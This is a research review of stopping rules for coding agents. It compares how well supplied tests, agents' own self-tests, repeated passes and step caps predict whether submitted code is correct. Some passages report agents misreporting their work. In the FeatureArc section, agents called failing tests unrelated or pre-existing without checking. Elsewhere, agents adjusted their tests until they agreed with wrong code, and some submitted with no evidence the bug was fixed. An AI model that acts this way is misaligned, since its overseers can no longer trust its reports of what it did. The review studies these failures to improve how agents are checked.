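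A typical input often doesn't exercise the behaviour that changed. In 18 of the 52 affected tasks in the test set, even the old, unrepaired program passed the typical-input check. Chen and colleagues therefore added one *edge input* per task, written from the release note to exercise the change. They got the expected output by running the old program on the old version of the software. Across all the possible repairs, adding this input lowered the false acceptance rate from 41% to 6.5%, and the check still rejected 1% of correct repairs.

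The table gives wrong releases per attempt. The menu columns average over the documented software changes, so Qwen3-8B's rate differs slightly from the pooled rate of 98 in 456.

| Model | Menu repairs, typical input | Menu repairs, edge input added | Whole programs, typical input | Whole programs, edge input added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 5.7% | not tested | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 18.1% | 2.0% | 12.0% | 2.9% |
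| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 12.0% | 1.8% | 22.6% | 4.3% |

In the menu experiment, the models could also see the edge input before choosing a repair, so some of the improvement may come from better repairs instead of the stricter check. The whole-program experiment isolates the effect of the check, because the models wrote their programs without seeing the edge input and couldn't revise them. The reduction was still large, and every correct program that ran cleanly on the typical input also passed the stricter check.

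GPT-5.6-luna benefited less. Its whole-program rate fell only from 8.2% to 5.8%, and about half of its wrong programs still passed the edge input. There were only 23 wrong programs, too few for a firm estimate.

Testing with one edge input also misses some wrong repairs. Chen and colleagues added to the menu wrong repairs that matched the old program's output on typical inputs. Of 297 such repairs in the test set, 31 still passed with the edge input. Some had a slightly wrong threshold, while others failed only in a part of the changed range that the edge input did not test. Three more inputs from a separate GPT-5.6-luna call, which was given neither the old program nor the hidden inputs, caught 21 of the 31.

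The models' own test inputs helped less than the edge input. They reduced Qwen3-8B's wrong menu releases from 98 to 80 and gpt-oss-20b's from 71 to 47, but neither reduction was statistically significant. With the edge input, the counts were 24 and 8.

The researchers wrote both the edge inputs and the hidden inputs from the same release notes, which may make the edge inputs look more effective than they are. But inputs from the separate GPT-5.6-luna call worked nearly as well on the original menu, with a false acceptance rate of 7%, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the researchers' knowledge of the hidden inputs.

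### Visible, challenge and hidden tests

Supplied tests worked much better in an experiment by Gao, Yang and Yang (*Looping Is Not Reliability*, 2026). They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 30 faulty HumanEval programs to repair and split the HumanEval+ inputs into visible, challenge and hidden tests. The model could get feedback only from the visible tests. The challenge tests served as a stricter release check, and the hidden tests were withheld until the runs ended. A program counted as correct only if it passed all three sets.

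The model made three revisions in each of 900 runs, whether or not it had already succeeded. The runs covered six kinds of feedback, some of it deliberately outdated or misleading. Gao and colleagues then applied different stopping rules to the same revisions. Each rule submitted the first revision that met its conditions, or nothing if none of the three did.

| Condition for submission | Runs with a submission | Wrong share of submissions | Runs with a right submission |
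|---|---|---|---|
| Model declares itself finished | 99.8% | 29.5% | 70.3% |
| Model declares itself finished and visible tests pass | 79.7% | 2.4% | 77.8% |
| Model declares itself finished and challenge tests pass | 77.8% | 0% observed | 77.8% |

Requiring the visible tests to pass prevented 248 of 265 wrong submissions. It also increased the number of right ones, because the loop kept revising programs that the model would have submitted too early. The rule added about half a revision per run.

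The tasks favoured the rule in two ways. In at least 27 of the 30, the visible tests failed on the original faulty program, so a pass showed that the code had changed in a relevant way. The HumanEval+ tests also share a common origin, so the visible inputs probably resemble the hidden ones more than a user's examples would. In the 18 migration tasks where the unrepaired program already passed, a pass did not show that the code had changed. When the task is to repair existing code, the agent can find out whether the original program already passes by running the supplied tests before any edit.

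With only 30 tasks, the 2.4% rate has a 95% interval from 0 to 7.7%. The 0% rate for the challenge tests is compatible with a true rate of up to 9.5%. A program also had to pass the challenge tests to count as correct, so one that passed them could count as wrong only if it failed the visible or hidden tests.

### An old result applied to changed code

The first-pass rule requires a test result for the exact code the agent is about to submit. If the code changes after the test run, the old result no longer applies.

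Gao and colleagues tested what happens when an agent receives an outdated result. In task HumanEval/89, the correct program encrypts text by moving each letter four places along the alphabet, but an earlier, faulty version moved each letter twelve places. The researchers gave the 7B model the corrected program with the faulty version's failure report, which they presented as a report on the current code. The inputs and expected outputs in the report were valid. In all five runs, the model changed the shift from four back to twelve.

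Across 27 tasks, outdated failure reports led the 7B model to break a correct program in 12 of 135 attempts, compared with 5 of 135 when the report was current. For the 14B version, the figures were 34 and 4. Only the 14B model's difference was statistically significant, and that model no longer made the mistake on HumanEval/89. The experiment reused failures, but an old pass would be just as invalid. If an agent tests a program, edits it and relies on the earlier pass, it submits code that the tests never ran on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a related fault, in which an automated check runs on an outdated copy of the repository.

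Gao and colleagues propose storing a fingerprint of the code with each test result and refusing to use the result once the fingerprint no longer matches. In a replay, this blocked all 12 and all 34 of the harmful revisions. Under a stricter stopping rule that required up-to-date feedback, a pass on the challenge tests and approval by a second model, agents submitted code in only 38.4% of runs. Without the requirement for up-to-date feedback, they submitted in 76.9%. The experiment supplied outdated feedback or none in half the runs, so the drop in submissions probably reflects its design more than the effect the requirement would have in ordinary use.

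### When the stopping tests are also the scoring tests

Studies of repair loops often report large gains without showing how many submissions were wrong. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) tested seven models on 164 HumanEval problems and 257 MBPP problems, with up to five attempts at each. After a failed attempt, the model received its previous code and the error message. The loop ended when the code passed all the benchmark's tests, and the problem counted as solved.

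All seven models improved over the repair rounds. On HumanEval, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 67.1% to 76.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 86.6% to 96.3%. The gains on MBPP were larger, between 16 and 30 percentage points. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds.

These success rates cannot show wrong releases, because the same tests both stop the loop and score the result. A wrong release can be detected only if the program fails a separate test after passing the stopping tests. Without one, a program that passes because of a gap in the tests counts as a success. The only failures counted are the problems on which no attempt passed, which on HumanEval ranged from 6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 38 for Llama 3.1 8B.

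The reported curves also cannot go down, since a problem stays solved once it has passed. The programs accepted in later rounds are the most suspect, because they come from the tasks the model found hardest. Running the final programs on the additional tests from EvalPlus would show how many of the gains are real. Arimbur's figures are still evidence that error messages help models pass tests they had failed, but the increase in correct programs could be smaller than the increase in passing ones.

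### Where the rule works well

The first-pass rule is reliable when the supplied tests include the difficult cases. Silva and Perera argue that a program that passes public tests with complex edge cases is very likely correct, but that trivial examples lead to false confidence. They compared CodeSIM with their own system, DryRUN, which never runs the code or sees example tests. On 37 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench, CodeSIM produced more programs than DryRUN that passed the public tests but failed the hidden ones.

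The number of false passes alone doesn't show which system is better, because it leaves out wrong programs that also fail the public tests. With Gemini 3 Flash, CodeSIM solved 57.7% of the hard problems and DryRUN solved 49.6%, even though CodeSIM had more false passes. With GPT-5 mini, CodeSIM solved 41.4% and DryRUN solved 53.2%. So public tests can improve the overall success rate even when they leave many false passes.

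The number of attempts matters less if the tests rarely accept wrong code. Iyengar shows that, over N independent attempts, accepting wrong programs lowers the success rate by at most N times the average false acceptance rate. For five attempts and a false acceptance rate of 1%, the loss is at most five percentage points. At 30%, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it no longer limits the loss.

Stopping at the first pass also prevents further edits from breaking a correct program. When Gao and colleagues forced their model to keep revising with up-to-date failure reports, 82.0% of programs were correct after the first revision and only 67.3% after the second. By the third revision, 16% of runs had produced a correct program and then replaced it with an incorrect one.

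## Stopping when the agent's own tests pass

When a task comes without tests, as most repository tasks do, an agent can submit once the tests it wrote pass. Some wrong code passes these tests too, partly because the same model wrote the patch and chose what to check.

### Two ways a self-test can miss the error

An agent's own test may also pass on the original faulty code. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that repairs how a routine formats dates for different locales, but tests only that the output is a string, which it was before the edit.

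A self-test may also repeat the misreading behind the patch. Suppose a developer wants users who enter too high a page number to see the last page of results, but the agent thinks they should see an error message. It writes code that raises the error and a test that expects it. The test fails on the old code, which returned an empty page, and passes on the new code, so it looks like a good bug-discriminating test even though the patch is wrong.

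More thorough testing does little about shared misreadings. Let m be the share of wrong patches whose misreading the tests repeat, and g the share of the other wrong patches that the tests accept. The false acceptance rate is then

f = m + (1 − m)g.

If, for illustration, an agent's tests share the misreading behind 40% of its wrong patches (m) and miss 10% of the other wrong patches (g), then 46% of wrong patches pass (f), and a pass can multiply the odds that the patch is right by at most 2.2. Catching all the other wrong patches would raise that limit only to 2.5, while eliminating shared misreadings would raise it to 10. A supplied test usually has a smaller m, because its author read the requirement independently of the agent.

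### Replaying each check on three versions of the code

Xu and Wu measured how often a passing self-test has anything to do with the bug. They recorded gpt-5.6-sol on 110 tasks, half from SWE-bench Verified and half from SWE-rebench, a collection of more recent issues. Their method works as follows:

1. Once the agent has made its first edit to the program, record every command that checks the code, together with the exact state of the files.
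2. Separate the agent's test files from its changes to the program.
3. Run the same command with the same test files on the original buggy code, on the candidate, and on the developers' fix.
4. Set the check aside as flaky if it passed for the agent but the replay on the candidate disagrees.

The separation keeps the agent's patch out of the other two versions. Some tests still cannot run on the buggy code, for example because they import a function that only the patch defines. Xu and Wu exclude these tests from the comparison.

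The 643 completed runs contained 3,730 checks. Of these, 797 did not pass when the agent ran them, 370 could not be compared, and 15 were flaky. The other 2,548 passed for the agent, and the two replays show how informative each pass was.

| On the buggy code | On the developers' fix | Checks | Share | What the pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 1,007 | 39.5% | The patch changed the faulty behaviour as the developers' fix does |
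| Fails | Fails | 370 | 14.5% | The patch changed something, but the check would reject the developers' fix |
| Passes | Passes | 1,141 | 44.8% | The patch did not break what the check covers |
| Passes | Fails | 30 | 1.2% | The patch kept behaviour that the developers' fix changes |

The last two rows make up 46.0% of the comparable passing checks. The agent could not have learned from any of these whether it had fixed the bug. They may still have been worth running, since they can catch regressions.

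One good check can make up for many uninformative ones, so the per-run figures matter more. Of the baseline runs, in which the agent worked without added messages, 72.9% contained at least one check that failed on the buggy code and passed on the candidate. But 23.8% ended with a submission for which every comparable passing check would also have passed on the buggy code. Xu and Wu call this *evidence-inadequate closure*. On a subset of 20 tasks, its rate was 18.9% for gpt-5.6-sol and 40.5% for another OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra.

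The 46.0% covers all 643 runs, and in about a third of them the agent received feedback designed to improve its tests. The share without that feedback is therefore probably somewhat higher. The study omits checks the agent ran before its first edit, but a check that exposes the bug then supports the patch only if the agent repeats it after editing, and the study counts the repeat. A larger weakness is that the method treats the developers' fix as the standard. If a bug has several valid fixes, a test that rejects the developers' version may be reasonable.

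### Telling the agent what its test showed

The replay on the buggy code does not need the developers' fix, so a scaffold can run it while the agent is still working. Xu and Wu tested whether giving the agent the result helps. The agent attempted each task twice under each of three conditions: no messages, a general reminder after each passing check, and the replay result after each passing check. The reminder was to consider whether the check was sensitive to the reported behaviour. The replay message included the same advice and whether the check also passed on the original code.

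| | No messages | Reminder | Replay result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence-inadequate closure | 23.8% | 21.4% | 13.6% |
| At least one bug-discriminating check | 72.9% | 75.8% | 83.2% |
| Patch passes the hidden tests | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.8% |

Compared with the reminder, the replay result reduced evidence-inadequate closures by 7.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 12.9) and increased the share of runs with a bug-discriminating check by 7.4 points. Before the experiment, Xu and Wu set 10 points as the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Both estimates are below that, though the intervals don't rule out an effect that large. The reminder alone accounts for 3.2 points, roughly a third of the total improvement over the baseline, but that effect could be due to chance.

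The replays took a median of 11 seconds per run, but their benefit did not appear in the two other set-ups that Xu and Wu tried, each on 20 tasks. With gpt-5.6-terra, the reminder reduced evidence-inadequate closures by 7.5 points, and adding the replay result had no detectable further effect. In a scaffold that made gpt-5.6-sol plan first and verify before submitting, the rate was already low, at 8.3%, without any messages. Both experiments were too small to rule out a moderate effect.

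Repair success differed by only 0.5 points between the replay result and the reminder, with an interval from −3.7 to 4.7. Better evidence could still help. Only about 7 runs in 100 gained a bug-discriminating check, so even if a third of those had gone from a wrong patch to a right one, success would have risen by about 2.5 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

The table also shows that a bug-discriminating check does not guarantee a correct patch. With replay results, 83.2% of runs had such a check and 66.8% produced a correct patch, so at least 16% of runs had one and still failed. The measure counts a check from any point after the first edit, so some of these agents may have broken the patch later. Others may have fixed one symptom of the bug and tested only that.

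Evidence quality helps predict which runs succeed. Xu and Wu fitted a statistical model to task characteristics alone, and it ranked a successful run above a failed one 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Adding measures of evidence quality raised this to 69% and lowered the average squared error of the predicted probabilities from 0.231 to 0.203. This association does not mean that better tests produced better patches, because bugs that are easy to test may also be easy to fix. But a stopping rule only needs to predict failure, so a scaffold could still treat a run without any bug-discriminating check as a riskier submission.

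### How little a final pass can mean

*FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found almost no connection between the result of an agent's last self-test and the correctness of its code. The study used 73 features, each built in 2 to 10 stages, from the histories of 53 repositories in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. Ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, received the stages one at a time and extended their own earlier code. The conversation continued from one stage to the next, unlike in BOBA. The agents never learned whether a stage had passed the hidden tests.

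In 73.8% of stages, the agent's last test run passed. The table compares these stages with all stages, counting a stage as correct if it passes the hidden tests for its new behaviour.

| | Correct, all stages | Correct, last self-test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| After a correct stage | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| After a failed stage | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In every row, a passing self-test raises the chance that the code is correct by one or two percentage points. Stages that ended on a failing self-test were correct 45.2% of the time. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 5.5, whose code was correct 68.6% of the time after a pass and 68.1% after a failure.

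The table suggests that self-tests are about equally uninformative everywhere, although Wang and colleagues describe them as least reliable after a failed stage, where three passes in four are false. More passes are false there because the code is less often right to begin with. Agents missed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, then built on the faulty code and tested mainly the new part.

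Based on the overall rates, an estimated 77% of correct stages and 70% of wrong ones (the false acceptance rate) ended on a passing self-test, so a pass multiplies the odds that the code is right by only about 1.1. In BOBA, too, submissions after a passing run were wrong almost as often as submissions in general.

In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test, the agent claimed that the failure was unrelated or had existed before. It had checked this by running the same test on the stage's starting code in only 23 of the 321. Given how many of the stages were correct, many of these claims may have been true, but the agent usually had no evidence for them.

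Agents' code was somewhat more likely to be correct when their own tests covered more of the specification. Wang and colleagues had three language models label whether an agent's checks covered every acceptance criterion in the specification. When the checks covered every criterion, 54.9% of stages were correct, compared with 42.1% when they covered only some. A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the labels in a sample.

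Even when the agent's checks covered every criterion, 45% of stages were still wrong. Most of these failures followed an earlier error that the agent had not noticed, but Wang and colleagues found 239 in which the earlier code was sound and the last run passed, yet the hidden tests failed. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these 239 failures, and a missed case or a partial implementation caused 24.3%.

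The hidden tests were mostly fair. In 34 of 60 sampled stages, a specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the code failed. That expectation followed from the specifications in another 12 stages and from the existing repository in the other 14. So the agents had written checks for the right criteria but with the wrong expected results, which is the shared misreading described above. A more detailed list of criteria would not necessarily prevent it.

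### Tests written apart from the patch

Models can write more discriminating tests than these. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write tests for 619 issues, then ran each set of tests on patches that other agents had produced. By the benchmark's own tests, 27,749 of these patches were right and 54,830 were wrong, or about 45 and 89 per issue. A good set of tests has to fail on the buggy code and pass on the developers' fix, accept the other right patches, and reject the wrong ones.

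| Test writer | Fails on the bug, passes on the fix | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Issues with no mistake of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59.3% | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |

The last column requires the right verdict on every patch for an issue, which is hard when there are more than 130 patches. Lu and colleagues also removed issues that most test writers found easy, so the rates would probably be higher on an ordinary sample. The middle columns are more relevant to stopping. GPT-5.6-sol's tests let through at most 11% of wrong patches but accepted only half of the right ones.

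One set of tests written by GPT-5.6-sol accepted a wrong patch and also rejected a correct one. The issue was that Caddy, a web server, failed to start when a global setting listed several network addresses. The tests failed on the buggy code and passed on the developers' fix, as they should. They accepted the wrong patch because they did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests check. They rejected the correct patch because they required an error when the setting was empty. Neither requirement appears in the issue, so part of the disagreement comes from the official tests.

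In an earlier study of short programs, the main problem was also that tests rejected correct code. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 write a program and ten tests from each problem's description. The tests' expected outputs were often wrong. On HumanEval, all ten were correct in only 59% of GPT-4o's test sets and 44% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's.

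As a result, a third of GPT-4o's HumanEval programs were right but failed its own tests, while only 2.4% were wrong and passed. The models then revised correct code. After two rounds of revision with detailed failure reports, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on HumanEval+ dropped from 89.0% to 79.3%. When correct tests replaced its own, the rate rose to 94.5%. Telling the model only that its program had failed did less damage than showing it the test's incorrect expected output.

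The three studies are easier to compare if one calculates how much a pass raises the odds that the code is right:

| Tests | Right code that passes | Wrong code that passes | A pass multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FeatureArc, agent's last self-test | 77% | 70% | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o's tests, MBPP | 68% | 33% | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o's tests, HumanEval | 62% | 20% | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o's tests, LiveCodeBench | 30% | 4% | 7.3 |
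| GPT-5.6-sol's tests, SWEPatchTest | 50% | at most 11% | at least 4.4 |

GPT-4o is a far weaker model than any in FeatureArc, yet its tests were more informative about whether the code was correct. The tasks differ, but the timing of the tests is a likely reason. GPT-4o wrote its tests from the problem description, and the figures come from the first run of those tests on its first program. In SWEPatchTest, the test writer had not written the patches. A FeatureArc agent could revise both its code and its tests until they agreed, and the figures cover only the final versions. By then the agent had removed most of the disagreements that could have exposed an error, by fixing the code or changing the test.

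Good tests are also hard to get just by asking for them. *REAgent* (2026) describes a system that derives structured requirements from an issue before it repairs the code. A generated test script counted as correct if it reproduced the bug, passed on the developers' fix and raised no false regression alarms. Plain requests for tests produced correct scripts only 13% of the time. The system's own method averaged between 23% and 46%, and the average rose with the number of iterations.

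### Writing more tests

If an agent's own tests are weak evidence that its code is correct, writing more of them may not help much. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the tasks and wrote new test files on 2.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote new test files on 97.6%.

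Models differ in many ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions for the same model. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file per task, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. GPT-5.2 started to write tests on 93% of the tasks, but solved 359 tasks under both the original and the changed instructions. The number of tasks solved fell from 371 to 366 for Gemini 3 Pro, from 317 to 304 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and from 300 to 291 for DeepSeek. None of these changes was statistically significant.

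The experiment varied only the writing of new test files. All four models could still run the repository's tests or check their code with short commands. The two models that had to work without new test files both solved slightly fewer tasks, and the interval for Kimi K2 Thinking includes a loss of 6.4 percentage points. Chen, Peng and colleagues say they have not shown that working with and without new test files is equally effective. Kimi K2 Thinking did clearly cost less to run without them, using 49% fewer input tokens.

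The content of the test files may explain some of this, because most of the statements in them print values rather than check them. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 statements that print a value and 5 *assertions*, which stop the program if a condition is false. Printing values can help the model understand the program, but a script that only prints them will finish without an error even if they are wrong. A scaffold that treats a clean exit as a pass would therefore accept any code that doesn't crash.

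### When models choose to end

An agent can keep working after its own tests pass, and models differ in what they do at that point. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that writes its tests before the code and then revises both for up to ten rounds. After each passing run, the agent prompts the model to consider whether the tests are thorough enough. The model can then strengthen them, change the code or end the task. They tried this with three models on 455 problems from RepoEval, where the agent has to fill in a missing function in a Python repository. The agent could not see the repository's own tests.

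DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most cautious about stopping. Much of its code passed its own tests in the first round, but it rarely stopped then. GPT-5-mini stopped more readily, though usually only after its code had passed. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct was the least strict about passing first, and from the middle rounds on it stopped on more tasks than the number where its code had passed its own tests.

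| Model | Correct after one round, without revision | Correct with up to ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 76.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct | 54.5% | 59.3% |

Of the three models, the more cautious ones gained more. Yu, Li and colleagues attribute part of DeepSeek's gain to its tendency to stop later. But DeepSeek also wrote better tests, and three models are too few to separate the two explanations. A fairer comparison would replay the same run under an earlier and a later stopping rule.

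Being able to revise the tests also seems to matter, since wrong tests are a poor guide if the agent cannot change them. When the models could change only their code after the first round, and not the tests, success rates dropped to 79.6% for DeepSeek and 70.1% for GPT-5-mini. Both did slightly better with no tests, when they just reread and revised their code (81.5% and 72.1%).

But revision can also leave the code and tests with the same error. Most of the wrong functions the agent submitted passed its own final tests. When Yu, Li and colleagues ran those tests on the correct function, some passed, so they were valid but too weak to catch the error, while others failed because they checked for the wrong behaviour. Xu and Wu report that in *To Run or Not to Run* (2026), by Lin and colleagues, failed runs by commercial agents had also often passed the agents' own validation.

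## Waiting for a second pass or an unchanged patch

One passing self-test is weak evidence, so a more cautious scaffold could submit only after the agent's tests pass twice on the same patch, or j times for some larger j. It could also ignore the tests and submit once the patch has stayed the same for k commands. These rules are easy to apply because the scaffold only has to count passes or commands. But a repeated pass or an unchanged patch predicts the agent's next action better than it predicts whether the code is correct.

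### What a repeated result shows

A *deterministic* test always gives the same result on the same code. Once it has passed, it will pass again whether the code is right or wrong, so a second pass doesn't change the odds that the code is right. In the invented example of 1,000 tasks, 17.4% of submissions were wrong after one pass, and the share would still be 17.4% after a rerun. Someone who mistook the rerun for a fresh test would multiply the odds by 3.2 again and conclude that only 6% were wrong.

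A second pass adds evidence if the test is flaky, since a faulty program is less likely to pass twice in a row by chance. It can also add evidence if the agent runs different tests the second time. The version of the rule that Yang and colleagues studied allows different tests, because it requires the same patch but not the same test command.

Agents often rerun tests for more mundane reasons. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,200 runs of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal open-source scaffold. In 50% of tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 repeated a test without changing the patch, and mini-SWE-agent with MiniMax-M3 did so in 83%. Sometimes the agent lacked information on how to run the repository's tests, the output was cut off, or the agent kept returning to the same diagnosis. One Claude Code run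 executed the same test eight times and got the same module error each time.

A second pass on the same patch shows that the agent ran its tests again with no lasting edit in between, because any change to the patch restarts the count. The rule therefore lets the run continue while the agent revises and ends it once the agent seems to be only checking. It works as a forecast of whether the patch will change.

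An unchanged patch supports the same forecast without any test. But an agent may stop changing its patch either because it has finished or because it is stuck. PairCoder, a system described in *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), treats repetition as a sign of being stuck. If the same faulty code or feedback comes up again, the system drops its current plan and tries another.

### Replaying finished runs

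Yang and colleagues tested these rules on about 6,000 runs of eight open models. The tasks came from the nine SWE-bench Verified repositories for which they had working environments. The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran in two scaffolds. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only shell commands, while SWE-agent adds a file viewer, an editor and a review step before submission.

The replays run the recorded commands again without calling the model and score the patch after each command. Newer runs saved these patches as they went. Each rule is then compared with the full run on correctness and weighted token use. A cached prompt token counts as a tenth of an uncached one, and an output token counts as four uncached prompt tokens.

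Testing a stopping rule on recorded runs gives the same result as a live trial if the rule uses only what the agent had observed by that point, the rule only ends the run and chooses one of the existing patches, and the record includes the patches, outputs and token counts needed for the comparison. A reminder, a question or extra training would change what the agent does before it stops, so testing it requires new runs.

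The final patch, whether replayed or saved, matched the recorded one in 4,009 of 4,012 runs. This is encouraging, but it does not verify every intermediate patch.

Comparing a stopping rule's result with the result of letting the same run finish also removes most of the random variation between runs. Yang and colleagues calculate that this comparison needs 56 tasks to detect a two-point change in the share of tasks solved. Using separate runs with and without the rule would require 1,184 tasks, more than twice as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

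### First pass against second pass

A self-test passed in 60% of Qwen3.6-27B's runs in mini-SWE-agent. The model then ran 18 more commands, which made up 42% of the cost of those runs. In 80–87% of those runs, it submitted the same patch it had when the test passed.

Stopping earlier could therefore have saved a lot. The table compares each rule with letting the same runs finish, with changes given in percentage points of tasks solved.

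| Model and scaffold | First pass: cost saved | First pass: tasks solved | Second pass: cost saved | Second pass: tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | 24–31% | −3.9 at worst | 18–23% | −1.7 at worst |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | 59.9% | −5.4 | 54.2% | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | 19.0% | +1.7 | 13.5% | +0.9 |

The ranges cover several sets of tasks, including the 178 that Yang and colleagues used to design the rules. To check the second-pass rule, they ran Qwen3.6-27B twice more on each of 193 other tasks, with the criteria fixed in advance in an internal log. The rule saved 22.8% of the cost and lowered the share of tasks solved by 1.0 percentage point. They would call the rule *non-inferior*, meaning not meaningfully worse than letting the run finish, only if the 95% interval excluded a loss of more than two points. The interval did not exclude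 such a loss, so the saving is well supported, but the test did not establish that the rule is non-inferior.

An earlier analysis of the same 386 runs had passed this test. It recorded each patch as the difference between the working files and git's staging area, where a developer collects changes for the next commit. That difference left out any edits the agent had already staged, so some finished patches looked empty. Full runs therefore scored too low, which made stopping early look better than it was.

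| Rule and runs | Original scoring | Corrected scoring |
|---|---|---|
| First pass, 115 fresh tasks | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| Second pass, replication | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Last passing patch, replication | +1.3 | +0.3 |

The last row shows a rule that lets the run finish, then restores the last patch that passed a self-test if the agent later changed it and never saw its tests pass again. The rule's apparent benefit came largely from edits missing from the original scoring. The corrected scoring still leaves out new files and some partly staged changes, so a difference of a point or less is weak evidence that one rule is better than another.

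No single number of required passes, j, suits every agent. In SWE-agent, waiting for more than two passes helped. Requiring four saved 35% and 32% of the cost on two sets of tasks and changed the share solved by 0.0 and −0.6 points. Each further pass up to the fourth recovered between 0.6 and 2.6 points and used 0.8 to 8.4 million tokens per additional task solved. In mini-SWE-agent, each further pass changed the share solved by at most 0.1 points on 178 tasks, so waiting mostly added cost. On a separate set of 115 tasks, stopping at the first pass lost 3.0 points, and waiting was worthwhile if a solved task was valuable enough.

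Yang and colleagues also tried choosing j automatically, by requiring statistical confidence that stopping would spoil at most 2% of runs. This set j to four passes in both scaffolds, which saved only 4% in mini-SWE-agent.

The rules hardly ever ended a run for Qwen3-Coder, Gemma-4 or GLM-4.7-Flash, because a recognised self-test passed in at most 6% of each model's runs. Qwen3-Coder, for instance, mostly checked its work with its own scripts. Counting any Python script that finished without an error as a pass made the rules apply to more runs, with mixed results. Gemma-4-26B-A4B's solve rate was 2.2 points higher when it was stopped at its first such pass, since many of its runs otherwise hit a step or context limit. Qwen3.6-27B's solve rate was 8.7 points lower when it was stopped at the first pass and 5.7 points lower when it was stopped at the second, so waiting for a second pass did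 not make up for the weaker check.

### Step caps and unchanged patches

A simple cap on the number of steps did worse than counting passes. Pengfei Gao and Chao Peng proposed ending any run that reaches the 75th percentile of the agent's usual run length. On the recorded runs of Qwen3.6-27B, this saved 13–21% of the cost and lost 8–16 points. Under the same scoring, the second-pass rule saved 18–23% and lost at most 3 points. Submitting the current patch at the cap, instead of discarding it, reduced the cap's loss to at most 4.3 points. The cap does not depend on whether any test has passed, so it also cuts off long runs that are still progressing toward a correct patch.

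Yang and colleagues list the unchanged-patch rule among their baselines but report no separate result for it. The rule is attractive because it could end the runs of models that never use the repository's tests, but wrong patches also stay unchanged. When Qwen3.6-27B first passed a self-test in mini-SWE-agent, about 30% of its patches were wrong, and at most 20% of all its patches had changed by the end of the run. Even if all of those changes had been to wrong patches, a third of the wrong patches would have stayed unchanged.

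### Where the loss comes from

The change in the share of tasks solved, ΔQ, is the product of three quantities:

ΔQ = −r × u × δ.

Here r is the share of all runs that the rule ends, and u is the share of those runs in which the agent would have finished with a different patch. The *net repair*, δ, is the number of wrong patches that later work would have fixed, minus the number of right ones it would have broken, divided by the number of patches that would have changed. If δ is 0.08, later work would fix eight more patches than it broke for every 100 it changed.

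The table gives the values for the second-pass rule. Its first column combines r and u.

| Model and scaffold | Runs ended early whose patch would have changed (r × u) | Net repair per change (δ) | Tasks solved, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, SWE-agent | 35% | 0.08 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, mini-SWE-agent | about 4% | 0.07 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent | about 5% | −0.18 | +0.9 |

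In SWE-agent, the rule ended 88% of runs, and in 40% of those the patch would have changed later. Each later change would have gained 0.08 on average, so the loss was 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent, the patch would have changed in 10% of the stopped runs. The average gain from a later change was about the same in both scaffolds, so SWE-agent lost more because the rule prevented many more changes. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap entirely to the share of stopped runs in which the patch would have changed, but their figures imply that the rule also ended fewer runs in mini-SWE-agent, about 40%, which is less than half the rate in SWE-agent.

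DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke more patches than it fixed after its tests had passed twice. Ending its runs early therefore raised the share of tasks solved.

Rerunning the tests adds no evidence about the code, but waiting for a second pass lets the agent make the edits most likely to fix something, which tend to come between the first and second passes. For Qwen3.6-27B, net repair after the first pass was 0.14 in SWE-agent and 0.12 in mini-SWE-agent, and it was roughly half that after the second.

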